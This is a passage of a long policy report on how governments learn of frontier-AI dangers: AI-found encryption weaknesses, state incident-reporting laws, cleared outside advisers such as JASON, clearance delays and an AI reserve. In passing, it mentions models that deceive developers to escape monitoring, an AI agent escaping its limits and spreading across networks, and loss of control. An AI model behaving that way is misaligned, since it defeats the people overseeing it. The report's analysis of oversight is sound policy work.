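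Two companies found weaknesses separately, which strengthens this argument because models that reach the same level elsewhere can probably find them too. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If the same lag applied to mathematics and the American discoveries came in September, a foreign laboratory could match them between January and April 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting their own systems. Both assumptions are uncertain, but the example shows how little time secrecy might provide, even if it succeeded.

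One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A long pause would also stop useful work. Cryptographers learn to trust a new standard by trying to break it. If American companies stopped all such research, organizations would be moving to post-quantum encryption that was no longer being tested with the most capable American models.

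### The Super Intelligence Force and the duty to report

Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, while the encryption discoveries were still secret. Clayton has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The force also plans a system for reporting AI incidents. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. Clayton's role would make it easier to include classified findings in the report, but he would also be judging how well his own agencies had handled them.

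Two states already have reporting laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares them with the rule the NSA is considering.

| Rule | What a company must report | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to an authority such as the police |
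| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same kinds of incident | Within 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| NSA proposal | Significant findings in AI-assisted code-breaking | The NSA would get a first look | The NSA |

Neither state law would clearly have required a company to report Mythos or the encryption weaknesses as an incident. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by harm. The definition covers death or injury caused by a stolen or altered model or by a loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that finds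 a weakness in encryption during a test, while following its instructions, meets none of these criteria.

Another provision of SB 53 comes closer, requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Such an assessment might have mentioned advanced hacking or code-breaking. But the company makes the assessment, and three months is a long time when a rival may be only four months behind. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but it is an emergency agency with no particular expertise in cryptography.

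The federal system will therefore give officials little early warning if, like the states' systems, it requires reports only after an incident. It would also need to require companies to tell officials when an unreleased model does something that no public model can do and that could cause serious harm. This requirement is harder to write because a low threshold would produce reports about every model, while a high or vague one would let a company decide that its discovery does not qualify. The NSA's proposal avoids part of this problem by covering a single subject, but officials would have learned nothing about Mythos from it.

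Testing cannot easily replace such a duty. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA wants access to every model, but access alone would not necessarily have revealed the encryption weaknesses. Benchmarks measure performance on tasks with known solutions, while finding a new attack on encryption is research that may take a great deal of computing power and many failed attempts. The NSA's own mathematicians could have tried to find the weaknesses with the model, but they would have had to guess which problem to give it.

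Both warnings therefore depended on the companies' willingness to give them. The companies had good reasons to cooperate, since Anthropic was going to announce Mythos anyway and all of them rely on the same encryption as everyone else. Another company might have less reason to report a discovery that threatened only other people or would delay a profitable release. The reported pause adds to this problem, because a company that expects to lose months of research after reporting a discovery has a reason to delay the report, or to avoid testing for the capability at all. SB 53 helps somewhat by protecting certain employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

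### What a missed warning would look like

Both cases are known only through disclosures, so they cannot show how often companies fail to warn officials. The public could not distinguish between a company that never tested for a capability, one that found it and kept quiet, and one that told officials who then did nothing.

The first sign of dangerous hacking capabilities would probably be damage, as companies suffered break-ins through previously unknown flaws. Investigators would then have to work out whether an attacker had used an AI model. Something like this happened on a small scale in the summer, when a secret, unreleased OpenAI model played a part in a break-in at another company.

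Breaking an encryption system might leave no detectable damage. Someone who works out a secret key can read recorded messages without touching the sender's computer, and can forge a digital signature that passes every check. Outsiders might notice officials suddenly changing their advice without explanation, large companies hurrying to replace their keys, or experts who usually talk freely going quiet. All three happened in December 2026 after a warning did arrive, so outsiders cannot use these signs to tell a late warning from an early one.

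A government can also learn of a danger early enough for its own purposes without warning the public in time. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the encryption weaknesses and was using them to spy, which only people with access to classified information could answer. The same question arose in 2014 over Heartbleed, a flaw in a popular encryption program that let attackers read passwords from a server's memory. Bloomberg, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years, which the agency denied.

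Companies could make it easier to check how quickly they warn governments. When a model makes a dangerous discovery, the company could write a dated report, keep it secret and publish only its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Nobody could work out the report from the hash, but changing a single word of the report would produce a different hash. Once the danger had passed, the company could release the report, and anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the report had existed when the hash was published. Comparing that date with the date officials received the warning would show how long the company had waited, if it had written the report promptly.

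## Do governments need outside technical advisers with security clearances?

When Anthropic and OpenAI told the NSA in 2026 that their models had found weaknesses in common encryption, officials had to judge how serious the discovery was. The companies' researchers understood the mathematics but had a stake in what the government did next. The NSA's own mathematicians worked for an agency that might want to exploit the weaknesses. Independent cryptographers such as Filippo Valsorda had neither conflict of interest, but could only guess at what the companies had found.

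Supporters of cleared outside advisers want governments to give security clearances to a few experts in Valsorda's position who work for neither an AI company nor the government. They argue that most people who understand frontier AI work outside government, and that answering some questions about it also requires classified information. They add that company employees have a financial interest in the answers, while officials may have outdated knowledge or defend their agency's view.

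### Most of the experts work elsewhere

For *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI interviewed officials and outside experts about whom the US government could call on in an AI emergency. It concluded that the vast majority of American specialists in AI security work for companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research and development centers. The leading developers employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, while the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had just over 20 staff at the time. Top researchers at AI companies can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal pay is limited to six. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, but a number of them have since left.

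The overall picture is probably right, although the Institute had no complete list to count from, and even the government has no database of its cleared AI specialists. The Institute was also looking for people who could repair things in a crisis, which is a different job from giving advice. Removing a hidden fault from a power grid's AI system might take dozens of engineers, but five or six good people could tell an agency whether a report about a Chinese laboratory makes technical sense. A shortage of engineers is therefore a reason to hire more of them, but only a weak reason to appoint advisers.

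A better reason is that intelligence agencies keep their own scientists away from other scientists. The National Academies' *Leveraging Expertise from the Full U.S. S&T Ecosystem* (2022) describes intelligence scientists who sit on the sidelines at conferences and rarely talk to anyone. Some have to wear name tags that give their employer only as "U.S. Government", so everyone in the room knows they work for an intelligence agency. Distrust is mutual, and some academics and company scientists avoid the agencies because of things the agencies did in the past.

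The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* (2021) also urged the agencies to make their analysts much more technically skilled. Both recommendations predate the current models, and the NSA has since gained access to some unreleased ones. But an analyst who can use a model still may not know what its developers are trying next or which of last year's promising ideas have failed.

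### When the answer depends on a secret

Advisers can answer many questions about AI without classified information. For example, anyone with enough computers can download and test Chinese open-weight models, so a security clearance would add little to that work.

An outside adviser's security clearance would add more if, for example, an informant claimed that a Chinese developer had trained a powerful model with a tenth of the usual computing power. An intelligence analyst can judge whether the informant was in a position to know and has been reliable before. A researcher who trains large models can judge whether the method could work, and may know that an American company tried it and gave up. They need to discuss the claim to evaluate it properly, and they can do that only if the researcher is allowed to see the report.

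Agencies can sometimes remove the secret information instead, as the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, did with the list of warning signs it gave Anthropic. An intelligence agency could leave out everything about the informant and ask an uncleared professor whether the training method is plausible. This doesn't work when asking the question would reveal the secret. If the NSA had asked a university cryptographer in the summer of 2026 whether a particular curve might be weak, it would have told the cryptographer which curve to examine.

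Officials need an outside adviser with a security clearance only when secret information could change the answer to a question and they can't ask the question without revealing that information. Few of their questions meet both conditions, but one that does is whether a rival is close to a breakthrough. Some strategists would base a decision to attack on the answer.

### Why not ask the companies or the officials?

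People with a stake in an answer can still be right, as Anthropic mostly was about Mythos. The stake matters most when nobody else can check the answer. Suppose officials ask an American developer how close a secret Chinese model is to its own. The developer might cite a close race to argue for lighter regulation or tighter export controls, or a comfortable lead to reassure investors. Officials couldn't tell from the answer whether either motive had influenced it.

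The claim that officials lack current knowledge is weaker than it used to be, because UK AISI has recruited many people from OpenAI and Google. There is better evidence that agencies defend their own views. In 2002, CIA analysts believed that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were poorly suited to that and probably for rockets. The intelligence agencies' joint estimate adopted the CIA's view and recorded the Energy Department's dissent, which turned out to be correct.

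That case also weakens the argument for outside advisers, because the specialists who got it right already worked for the government as cleared employees or contractors. Outsiders would have made a difference only if senior officials had been more willing to listen to them than to the Energy Department.

Still, there is a statistical reason to consult outsiders. Ten analysts in one agency might each estimate how many months a foreign developer is behind. In this example, their individual errors have a standard deviation of 3 months. They also share an error, with a standard deviation of 4 months, because they read the same reports and use the same methods. Averaging their estimates shrinks the individual errors but not the shared one, so the team's typical error is √(4² + 3²/10), or about 4.1 months. With a hundred analysts, it would still be about 4.0 months.

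If an outsider's typical error is 5 months, the same as a single analyst's, but unrelated to the team's, averaging the outsider's estimate with the team's reduces the error to √((16.9 + 25)/4), or about 3.2 months. This is a larger reduction than adding 90 analysts to the team would produce.

The calculation assumes that the outsider's mistakes are unrelated to the agency's. An adviser who hears only the agency's briefing will share many of its mistakes, and averaging won't remove them. Advisers therefore need to be able to ask for the underlying evidence and to hear from people who disagree with the agency.

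### Other ways to get the same advice

One alternative is to hire the experts as officials. Full-time employees can run tests, learn how the agency works and take responsibility for a decision. UK AISI shows that a government can recruit good people if it pays reasonably and gives them interesting work. Advisers who meet a few times a year couldn't have built UK AISI's simulated networks. If an agency can't afford both testers and advisers, it should hire the testers first.

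Outside advisers can be expensive. In 2019 the NNSA paid $5 million for three studies by JASON, a group of cleared academics, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). That is half of CAISI's current annual budget. But government officials can't provide an outside check on their own agency, and their knowledge of the newest models starts to go out of date once they leave an AI lab. The White House's quick removal of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, from CAISI also won't encourage others to leave a company for a government post.

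The National Academies propose a compromise in which academics get clearances, spend perhaps two years inside an intelligence agency and then return to their universities. They would arrive with fresh knowledge and have a job to go back to. Some of these positions would involve only unclassified or Secret work, because the highest clearances take a long time to get and require holders to submit their writing for government review for life.

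FFRDCs already employ many cleared specialists and have contracts with the government. The Institute for Law & AI considers them the easiest place to find help quickly, but doubts that they have enough AI experts. They also depend on the agencies that sponsor them. An FFRDC sometimes tells its sponsor that a project is failing, but its managers know that the sponsor will decide next year's funding. The conflict of interest is worse when the center would carry out the project it is assessing. Los Alamos, for example, both studies how plutonium ages in nuclear warheads and makes replacement parts.

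Governments could also publish more evidence for public debate. The best example for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. About 100 experts, led by the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, review published research on what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them, but do not recommend policies. A panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organizations advises them. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

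An open panel can include people who can't get security clearances. The Institute notes that most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and American clearances normally require citizenship. Other scientists can also check an open panel's sources and point out its mistakes. But the panel knows only what has been published. Anthropic announced Mythos two months after the second edition, and nobody could have learned from published research that summer that AI models had found weaknesses in encryption.

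A large public panel could establish what the open evidence supports, and a few cleared experts could then tell officials whether the classified evidence changes the conclusion. This would limit the number of people who need clearances.

The most serious objection to cleared advisers is that the clearance makes them dependent on the agency they advise. The agency usually chooses the question, pays for the work and decides which documents to provide, and it can stop asking for advice. Advisers who enjoy knowing secrets, or whose reputations rest on having access to them, therefore have a reason to avoid offending the agency. Clearances can also take critics out of the public debate. Valsorda could publish his theory about the encryption weaknesses because nobody had briefed him on them. If the NSA had consulted him in the summer, he might have given it excellent advice, but the public would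 have lost one of its best-informed commentators.

### How JASON works

JASON, which has given American agencies secret advice since 1960, is the best test of this objection. It has a few dozen members, mostly professors, and most have high-level clearances. Physicists founded the group, and biologists, computer scientists and others joined later. Members choose new members themselves, and the professors among them still have their university jobs if they displease the Pentagon.

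Agencies bring specific technical questions to JASON. Its members hear briefings, then spend about six weeks together each summer in California, working in small teams. They do their own calculations and write a report, which may be secret or public. They have much more time than a board that meets for an afternoon to hear officials present their plans.

The advice has sometimes been very useful. In 1995 JASON concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without more test explosions, which helped President Clinton decide to support a complete ban on nuclear tests. At other times the members lacked the expertise they needed. In 1966 they proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to stop North Vietnam from sending soldiers and supplies south. The Pentagon built a version of it, but it failed to stop the supplies.

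The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs several FFRDCs, handles JASON's contracts. Lobner explains that a single Pentagon contract let any agency order a study by adding money for a new task. JASON could therefore have many customers, but because they all used the same contract, one office could cut it off from all of them.

In 2002, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, managed JASON's contract and wanted JASON to accept three members of DARPA's choosing. JASON refused, and DARPA ended its support. A more senior Pentagon office took over the contract later that year, and JASON went on choosing its own members.

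In 2019 JASON nearly closed again. On 28 March, three days before its contract ran out, the Pentagon canceled plans for a new one. Representative Jim Cooper, who chaired the House subcommittee on strategic forces, revealed the decision at a hearing in April (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). The Pentagon said it now needed only one study. Twenty-eight members of Congress, mostly Democrats, wrote to demand a fuller explanation (Leone, 2019, *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA*). By then the NNSA had provided enough money to keep the group running until the end of January 2020 (Physics World, 2019, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*).

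The rescue left JASON dependent on the NNSA, whose plans it was judging. The agency wants to spend tens of billions of dollars to make new plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, partly because old plutonium changes as it decays. In 2006, JASON had found that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. In late 2019, when the NNSA was funding it, JASON sent a short letter urging the agency to restart production "as expeditiously as possible", according to Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex*.

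The timing looks bad, but the change had a scientific reason, since researchers had begun to see some effects of aging after 2010. JASON's next study also makes it harder to believe that the group simply tells the NNSA what it wants to hear. Congress ordered a full review, and JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not cast doubt on how the weapons perform today.

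The NNSA first released the summary of that review with every line of the findings blacked out, although the document was marked unclassified, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*. The agency released the full summary on 7 August but is still withholding the main report, according to Liang (2026), *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. The Union, which campaigns against new pits, treats the summary as a defeat for the agency in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026). That goes a bit too far, because although JASON weakened the case that aging makes new pits urgent, it also told the NNSA to establish the ability to make them in case problems appear later.

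JASON's members were therefore independent enough to give their sponsor an awkward answer. They couldn't make the sponsor publish it.

### What JASON got right and wrong about AI

In 2016 the Pentagon asked JASON to explain the sudden progress in AI and whether it was leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do any intellectual task a human can. JASON responded with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

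Much of JASON's advice was excellent. It saw that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, was transforming the field, and told the Pentagon that AI would become part of most future weapons and other defense systems. It noted that only large organizations with enough data and chips could still do some of the most advanced research. It also warned that these networks were unreliable and hard to verify. In one example, researchers added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda. People still saw a panda, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON explained that engineers could not know how a network with millions of parameters would respond to every possible input, a problem that testers still face.

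The members were much worse at predicting where the technology would lead. They saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in deep learning, advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on AGI, and wrote that most computer scientists considered warnings of an existential threat "at best uninformed". Within a decade, general-purpose models were doing a large share of the work at the companies that built them, and governments were discussing how to avoid losing control of AI. JASON also thought that policy was already holding back self-driving cars more than technology was, although in a later chapter it predicted that military versions would need at least ten years of difficult work.

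JASON made this mistake despite having most of the relevant facts. Its report explains how to train a network to predict the next word in a sentence, which is still the basis of chatbots. JASON also considered a photograph of a street musician and asked whether a passerby would put money in the musician's bag. No machine could discuss such a question in 2016, but JASON thought a big enough collection of data about human behavior might make it possible, which is close to what happened. JASON was probably right that the small research field then called AGI was making little progress, but it wrongly assumed that general abilities would have to come from that field.

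Every briefing JASON received was unclassified, so secrecy doesn't explain the error. The choice of speakers may explain some of it. Of the 17 people who briefed the group, nine worked at universities, seven for the government and only one, Peter Norvig of Google, for a company. The members did hear from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped to organize a public letter about the risks of AI, but his view was rare at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) reported that experts generally agreed human-level AI was many decades away.

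A panel of independent professors had thus made the same mistake as the rest of their profession. More security clearances would not have corrected it, because the people most likely to know better worked at the companies. JASON did advise the Pentagon to keep a group of knowledgeable staff who followed the fastest-moving parts of the field, and this could have limited the damage.

### Advising against the hydrogen bomb

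Few advisers have had more expertise or better access than the General Advisory Committee. Congress created it in 1946 to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, and the president appointed its nine members. Its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and another member, Enrico Fermi, had built the first nuclear reactor.

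In October 1949, a month after President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should rush to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Eight members met for three days and unanimously opposed a crash program. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he reluctantly favored going ahead.

The eight thought an effort to build the weapon had a "better than even chance" of success within five years. They objected mainly that its destructive power would have no limit and that it would be useful chiefly for killing civilians. They also thought producing its materials would take resources away from ordinary atomic bombs. Six members said the United States should never build it, while Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too.

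Most of the commissioners also opposed a crash program, but in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. American scientists tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, so the technical forecast was correct, though partly by luck, because the design the committee knew about in 1949 would not have worked. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one only in 1951.

Advice can still be useful when a president overrules it. Truman had an honest estimate of whether the bomb would work, from people who did not want it to. Their opposition made the estimate more believable, because they had a reason to call the bomb impossible but did not. But the committee's report combined a technical judgment, on which its members were the leading experts, with a moral and strategic one, on which they had no special authority. AI advisers will face the same difficulty if officials ask whether a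 more capable model is possible and the advisers think nobody should build it. They can give both opinions, but they should keep them separate so that officials who reject one don't ignore the other.

In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing at which officials used his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him. Two of the three members of the hearing board called his conduct in the dispute over the bomb disturbing, although the commission based its final decision on his character and his associations with Communists. Other scientists could see that the government was able to punish an adviser by revoking his clearance. The government annulled the decision in 2022.

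### Two boards that did not last

The Intelligence Science Board was closer to what supporters of cleared AI advisers now propose. Intelligence officials set it up in 2002 to bring in outside scientists on subjects of special importance to the agencies. Its best-known study, *Educing Information* (2006), found that the United States had done almost no scientific research on interrogation for more than 40 years, and that there was little evidence about which methods produce accurate information.

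By then the CIA had been using brutal methods on prisoners for about four years. The board could not have prevented this, since nobody had asked for such a study before the program began. Like the General Advisory Committee, it depended on the people it advised to ask the right question early enough. But the report was unclassified, so reformers outside the agencies could also use it. In 2009 the Obama administration created an interrogation team whose job included funding the missing research. Officials disbanded the board around 2010.

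Britain tried a different model in 2023, when its new Frontier AI Taskforce, the predecessor of UK AISI, announced a board to advise it on AI research and national security. The outsiders included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who was then running a research nonprofit and later joined CAISI. They sat alongside the director of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler; a deputy national security adviser; the government's chief scientific adviser for national security; and a senior doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the prime minister's AI summit, became vice-chair.

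The Taskforce's advisory board brought together people who understood the models and people who knew government secrets. The board was not clearly independent, because several members were senior officials with their own agencies to defend. The government did not say whether Bengio, a Canadian, or Christiano, an American, could see classified material. When the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, ministers said the board would advise the new body. The board has published no advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed a decision or mainly lent its members' reputations to a new organization.

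### What the useful groups had in common

| Group | Who chose its members | Could members see secrets? | Published advice | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, on the hydrogen bomb | The president | Yes | None at the time | Truman overruled it |
| JASON | Existing members | Yes | Some reports and summaries | Survived attempts to end its contract in 2002 and 2019 |
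| Intelligence Science Board | Intelligence officials | Yes | Its interrogation study | Officials disbanded it around 2010 |
| British Taskforce board | The British government | The officials could; the government did not say whether the outsiders could | None known | Passed to the AI Safety Institute |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair, with governments nominating an advisory panel | No | Everything | Second edition in 2026 |

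JASON has lasted the longest, and it is the only group in the table whose existing members choose the new ones. This selection method made it harder for DARPA to fill the group with people it liked, but experts tend to choose people who resemble them. A group with more members from companies in 2016 might have taken general-purpose AI more seriously, though it would also have had more conflicts of interest.

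JASON twice survived losing a sponsor because another office could take over and members of Congress who had used its work were willing to complain. The Intelligence Science Board had no such protection, and neither would an AI panel that worked only for the NSA. The panel would be harder to close quietly if CAISI, the Energy Department and the congressional intelligence committees could also commission its work.

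Advisers who work in the open can be dismissed too. The Department of Homeland Security scrapped an AI advisory board of company leaders, academics and others in March 2025. In all, the Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of outside science advisers, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026).

Publication made JASON's plutonium findings and the interrogation study useful to people the sponsoring agency hadn't consulted. An unclassified summary can't contain everything, but publishing one makes it harder for officials to misrepresent what their advisers told them. The British board may have given equally good advice, but without publication nobody can use it to judge the board or the government.

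The advisers also needed recent experience of the technology. Oppenheimer and Fermi had built atomic weapons, so they could estimate the chances that a new one would work. JASON's members were excellent scientists, but few worked on the most advanced AI. This requirement is probably the hardest to combine with independence on a frontier AI panel, because most people who have recently trained a frontier model own shares in a company that sells one.

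None of this proves that a particular rule produces good advice. The evidence covers only five groups, which worked on different subjects in different decades, and historians know most about the ones that caused disputes. JASON may have survived because its early members were famous physicists with friends in Congress, in which case a new panel that copied its rules would not get the same protection. The evidence is also incomplete because JASON's worst mistakes and greatest successes may still be classified.

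An agency could test the value of cleared outside advisers by giving the same classified questions to its own analysts and to a cleared outside panel, having each write down probabilities, and checking them a year later. A standard measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower scores are better. If the analysts gave a Chinese breakthrough a 30% chance and it happened, they would score 0.49. If the panel had said 80%, it would score 0.04. One question would show little, but after several dozen the agency would begin to see whether the panel's forecasts were good enough to justify the clearances.

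## How do outside advisers get access to classified information and to company models?

Outside advisers would need the government's permission to use secret evidence to forecast a Chinese breakthrough, and an American company's permission to compare that evidence with its unreleased model. Getting one permission does not grant the other, so even an evaluator working at Anthropic has no right to read a CIA report.

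### Getting a security clearance

An agency or one of its contractors has to sponsor anyone who applies for an American security clearance, so an adviser usually needs a formal appointment first. The adviser fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use, and foreign relatives and contacts. Investigators check the answers against records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview the adviser and people who know them. An official then weighs the findings against published guidelines. A large debt or a close relative in China can lead to more questions and a longer wait, but neither automatically rules someone out.

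For compartmented intelligence, the office in charge must then approve the adviser's access, and the adviser must sign another secrecy agreement and attend a briefing on the rules. The CIA and NSA often require a polygraph too. The adviser must read the material in a secure room, leave phones and laptops outside, and not take notes home. Advisers who live far from such a room may have to travel for a day to read even a short document.

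*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reported that a Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take from six months to over a year. Official averages from late 2024, which left out the slowest tenth of cases, were about four and a half months for Secret and eight for Top Secret. In 2004, Congress had set a target of 60 days.

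The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of the investigations, hopes that AI will shorten them. One of its officials described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass them to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Faster checks would help a great deal, but the background check is only part of the wait. If it took six months of an eight-month process and AI cut it to a few hours, the adviser would still wait about two months.

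AI can improve a lot while an adviser waits eight months for a clearance. In November 2026 METR estimated that the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 3.6 months. The best public models could already handle tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, that length would grow about 4.7 times in eight months, so an adviser who applied now would first enter the secure room when models could handle tasks of about 126 hours, or just over three working weeks. A two-month wait would reduce the growth to about 1.5 times, and a year's wait would increase it to about 10 times.

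METR's tasks are mostly software work, so these factors don't measure how much more dangerous the models would become. By the time an adviser can hear the agency's question, it may no longer matter, so agencies need to clear people before knowing what they will ask them. The delay is less of a problem for the adviser's knowledge, which won't necessarily go out of date if the adviser keeps working on new models while waiting.

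### Who can't get through

The citizenship requirement excludes many of the country's AI researchers. An agency can occasionally give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to specific classified information, usually no higher than Secret. That could be enough to answer a narrow question about a piece of software, but not to see most intelligence on Chinese laboratories.

Citizens can also have trouble getting a security clearance. Investigators ask about foreign relatives, property and close professional contacts, and an American AI researcher may have Chinese co-authors and former students all over the world. Those contacts may be why the researcher understands Chinese AI well. The Institute for Law & AI adds that rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage people from places such as Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

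Britain puts more weight on how long someone has lived in the country. Its highest common level of vetting normally requires about ten years' residence, because investigators need a record they can check. An AI researcher who moved to London three years ago would therefore struggle to get that clearance, even with a British passport.

### Finding experts in an emergency

The Institute for Law & AI studied a harder case, in which the government needs outside experts within days or weeks. It described seven possible emergencies. In one, an enemy remotely triggers a hidden flaw in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure. In another, an AI agent escapes its limits and spreads across networks. The Institute concluded that neither the hiring system nor the clearance system could bring in enough people in time.

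Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. The Institute thought three of them were the most promising. The first is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, under which an agency can borrow someone from a university or nonprofit and share the cost of their salary. It can't borrow anyone from a for-profit company, which rules out the staff of the leading developers. The second is to appoint company employees as experts or consultants, but they may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do. The third, a category of federal job called Schedule A, allows a wider range of work but doesn't allow cost sharing, so a well-paid researcher might have to take a large pay cut.

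Because of these limits, the three routes suit a small advisory panel better than the emergency teams the Institute had in mind. An engineer who spends two months removing malicious code from a government system might be replacing a regular employee, but a consultant who spends three days judging whether a training method could work isn't. The panel's members would still need clearances.

Some other obstacles have little to do with the law. The people who hire for agencies often don't know enough about AI to choose between candidates, and several agencies might try to hire the same person at once. A developer may also refuse to lend its best security engineers during a crisis because it needs them to protect its own systems.

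The cheapest of the Institute's six proposals is for agencies to list the AI specialists they already employ, with their skills and clearances. Agencies could also train their hiring staff and add crisis clauses to existing contracts so that contractors keep experts on call. Congress or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the federal civil service, could create a hiring route for AI security experts that is open to company employees.

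To speed up clearances, agencies could pay for more investigators, accept each other's clearance decisions and grant more interim clearances, which let someone start work before the full investigation ends. They could also consider fewer years of applicants' past drug use. But interim clearances carry some risk, because the agency shares secrets with someone it hasn't finished checking. That risk is easier to justify for Secret material about a software flaw than for a report that could expose an informant.

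The Institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps, the only one of its six proposals that it thought might be enough on its own. The government would vet and clear specialists in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods as special government employees. They would receive pay and job protection like those of military reservists. This would address the clearance problem well, because an eight-month wait does little harm if it ends before an emergency starts. However, the corps would cost money every year, even when there is no emergency.

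### The Strategic Reserve

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a civilian digital reserve whose members would work for the government for at least 38 days a year. Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, introduced bills to create a similar corps that year and again in 2023, but Congress passed neither.

President Trump then ordered a reserve without waiting for a new law. Section 5(b) of NSPM-11 gave OPM's director 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, in coordination with the homeland security secretary. The director also had to consult the intelligence, defense and energy chiefs, among others. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the reserve's members as "top non-governmental experts".

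The deadline passed on 3 October with no public launch. OPM may still have met it, because the order required the director only to begin the work. The order did not specify who could join, whether members would be paid or what they would have access to.

On 1 December, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment page at scout.gov. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarizes a report by The Washington Sun, which obtained screenshots. The page invited technology workers from private companies to join an on-call force that would advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would keep their jobs and help officials understand "where advanced models are reliable, where they fail". An OPM spokesperson said that staff had published the draft by mistake but that it reflected Trump's order.

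Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already have clearances, OPM could assemble the reserve quickly, but mostly from former officials, defense contractors and national laboratory staff. Few researchers who went straight from a doctorate to an AI company would qualify. OPM would reach more of the people it needs by recruiting uncleared experts now and sponsoring their clearances, as the Institute for Law & AI proposed.

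Members would probably become special government employees and could not advise on matters involving their own employers. OPM said it was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials. The restriction is sensible, but it could leave the reserve short of expertise when the government most needs it. If officials had asked the reserve about the encryption weaknesses, for example, members from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have had to recuse themselves. Members from universities or companies uninvolved in the discovery could have helped.

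Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, said of using unpaid outsiders in this way, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult." Wolfram reports that Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, thinks the government needs more than a "band aid" of temporary advisers, especially after pushing thousands of full-time technology workers out of federal jobs. A reservist who arrives during an attack needs someone inside the agency who knows how its systems work and can act on the advice, but CISA, which might be the first agency to need the reserve, has lost more than a thousand employees.

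The draft also seems to assume that officials need advice only in emergencies. But judging foreign progress in AI is continuous work, and an adviser who first sees the intelligence during a crisis can't tell what has changed in recent months. Regularly briefing even a small part of the reserve would improve its emergency advice.

### What companies let outsiders see

Companies decide how much access to give outsiders, from a few days of testing to a desk in their offices.

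| Access | What an outsider can examine | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The finished product, with its safeguards on | Unreleased models, and the product's abilities without safeguards |
| Pre-release testing | A particular version of a model for a limited time, sometimes with safeguards off | How the company trained the model and uses it internally |
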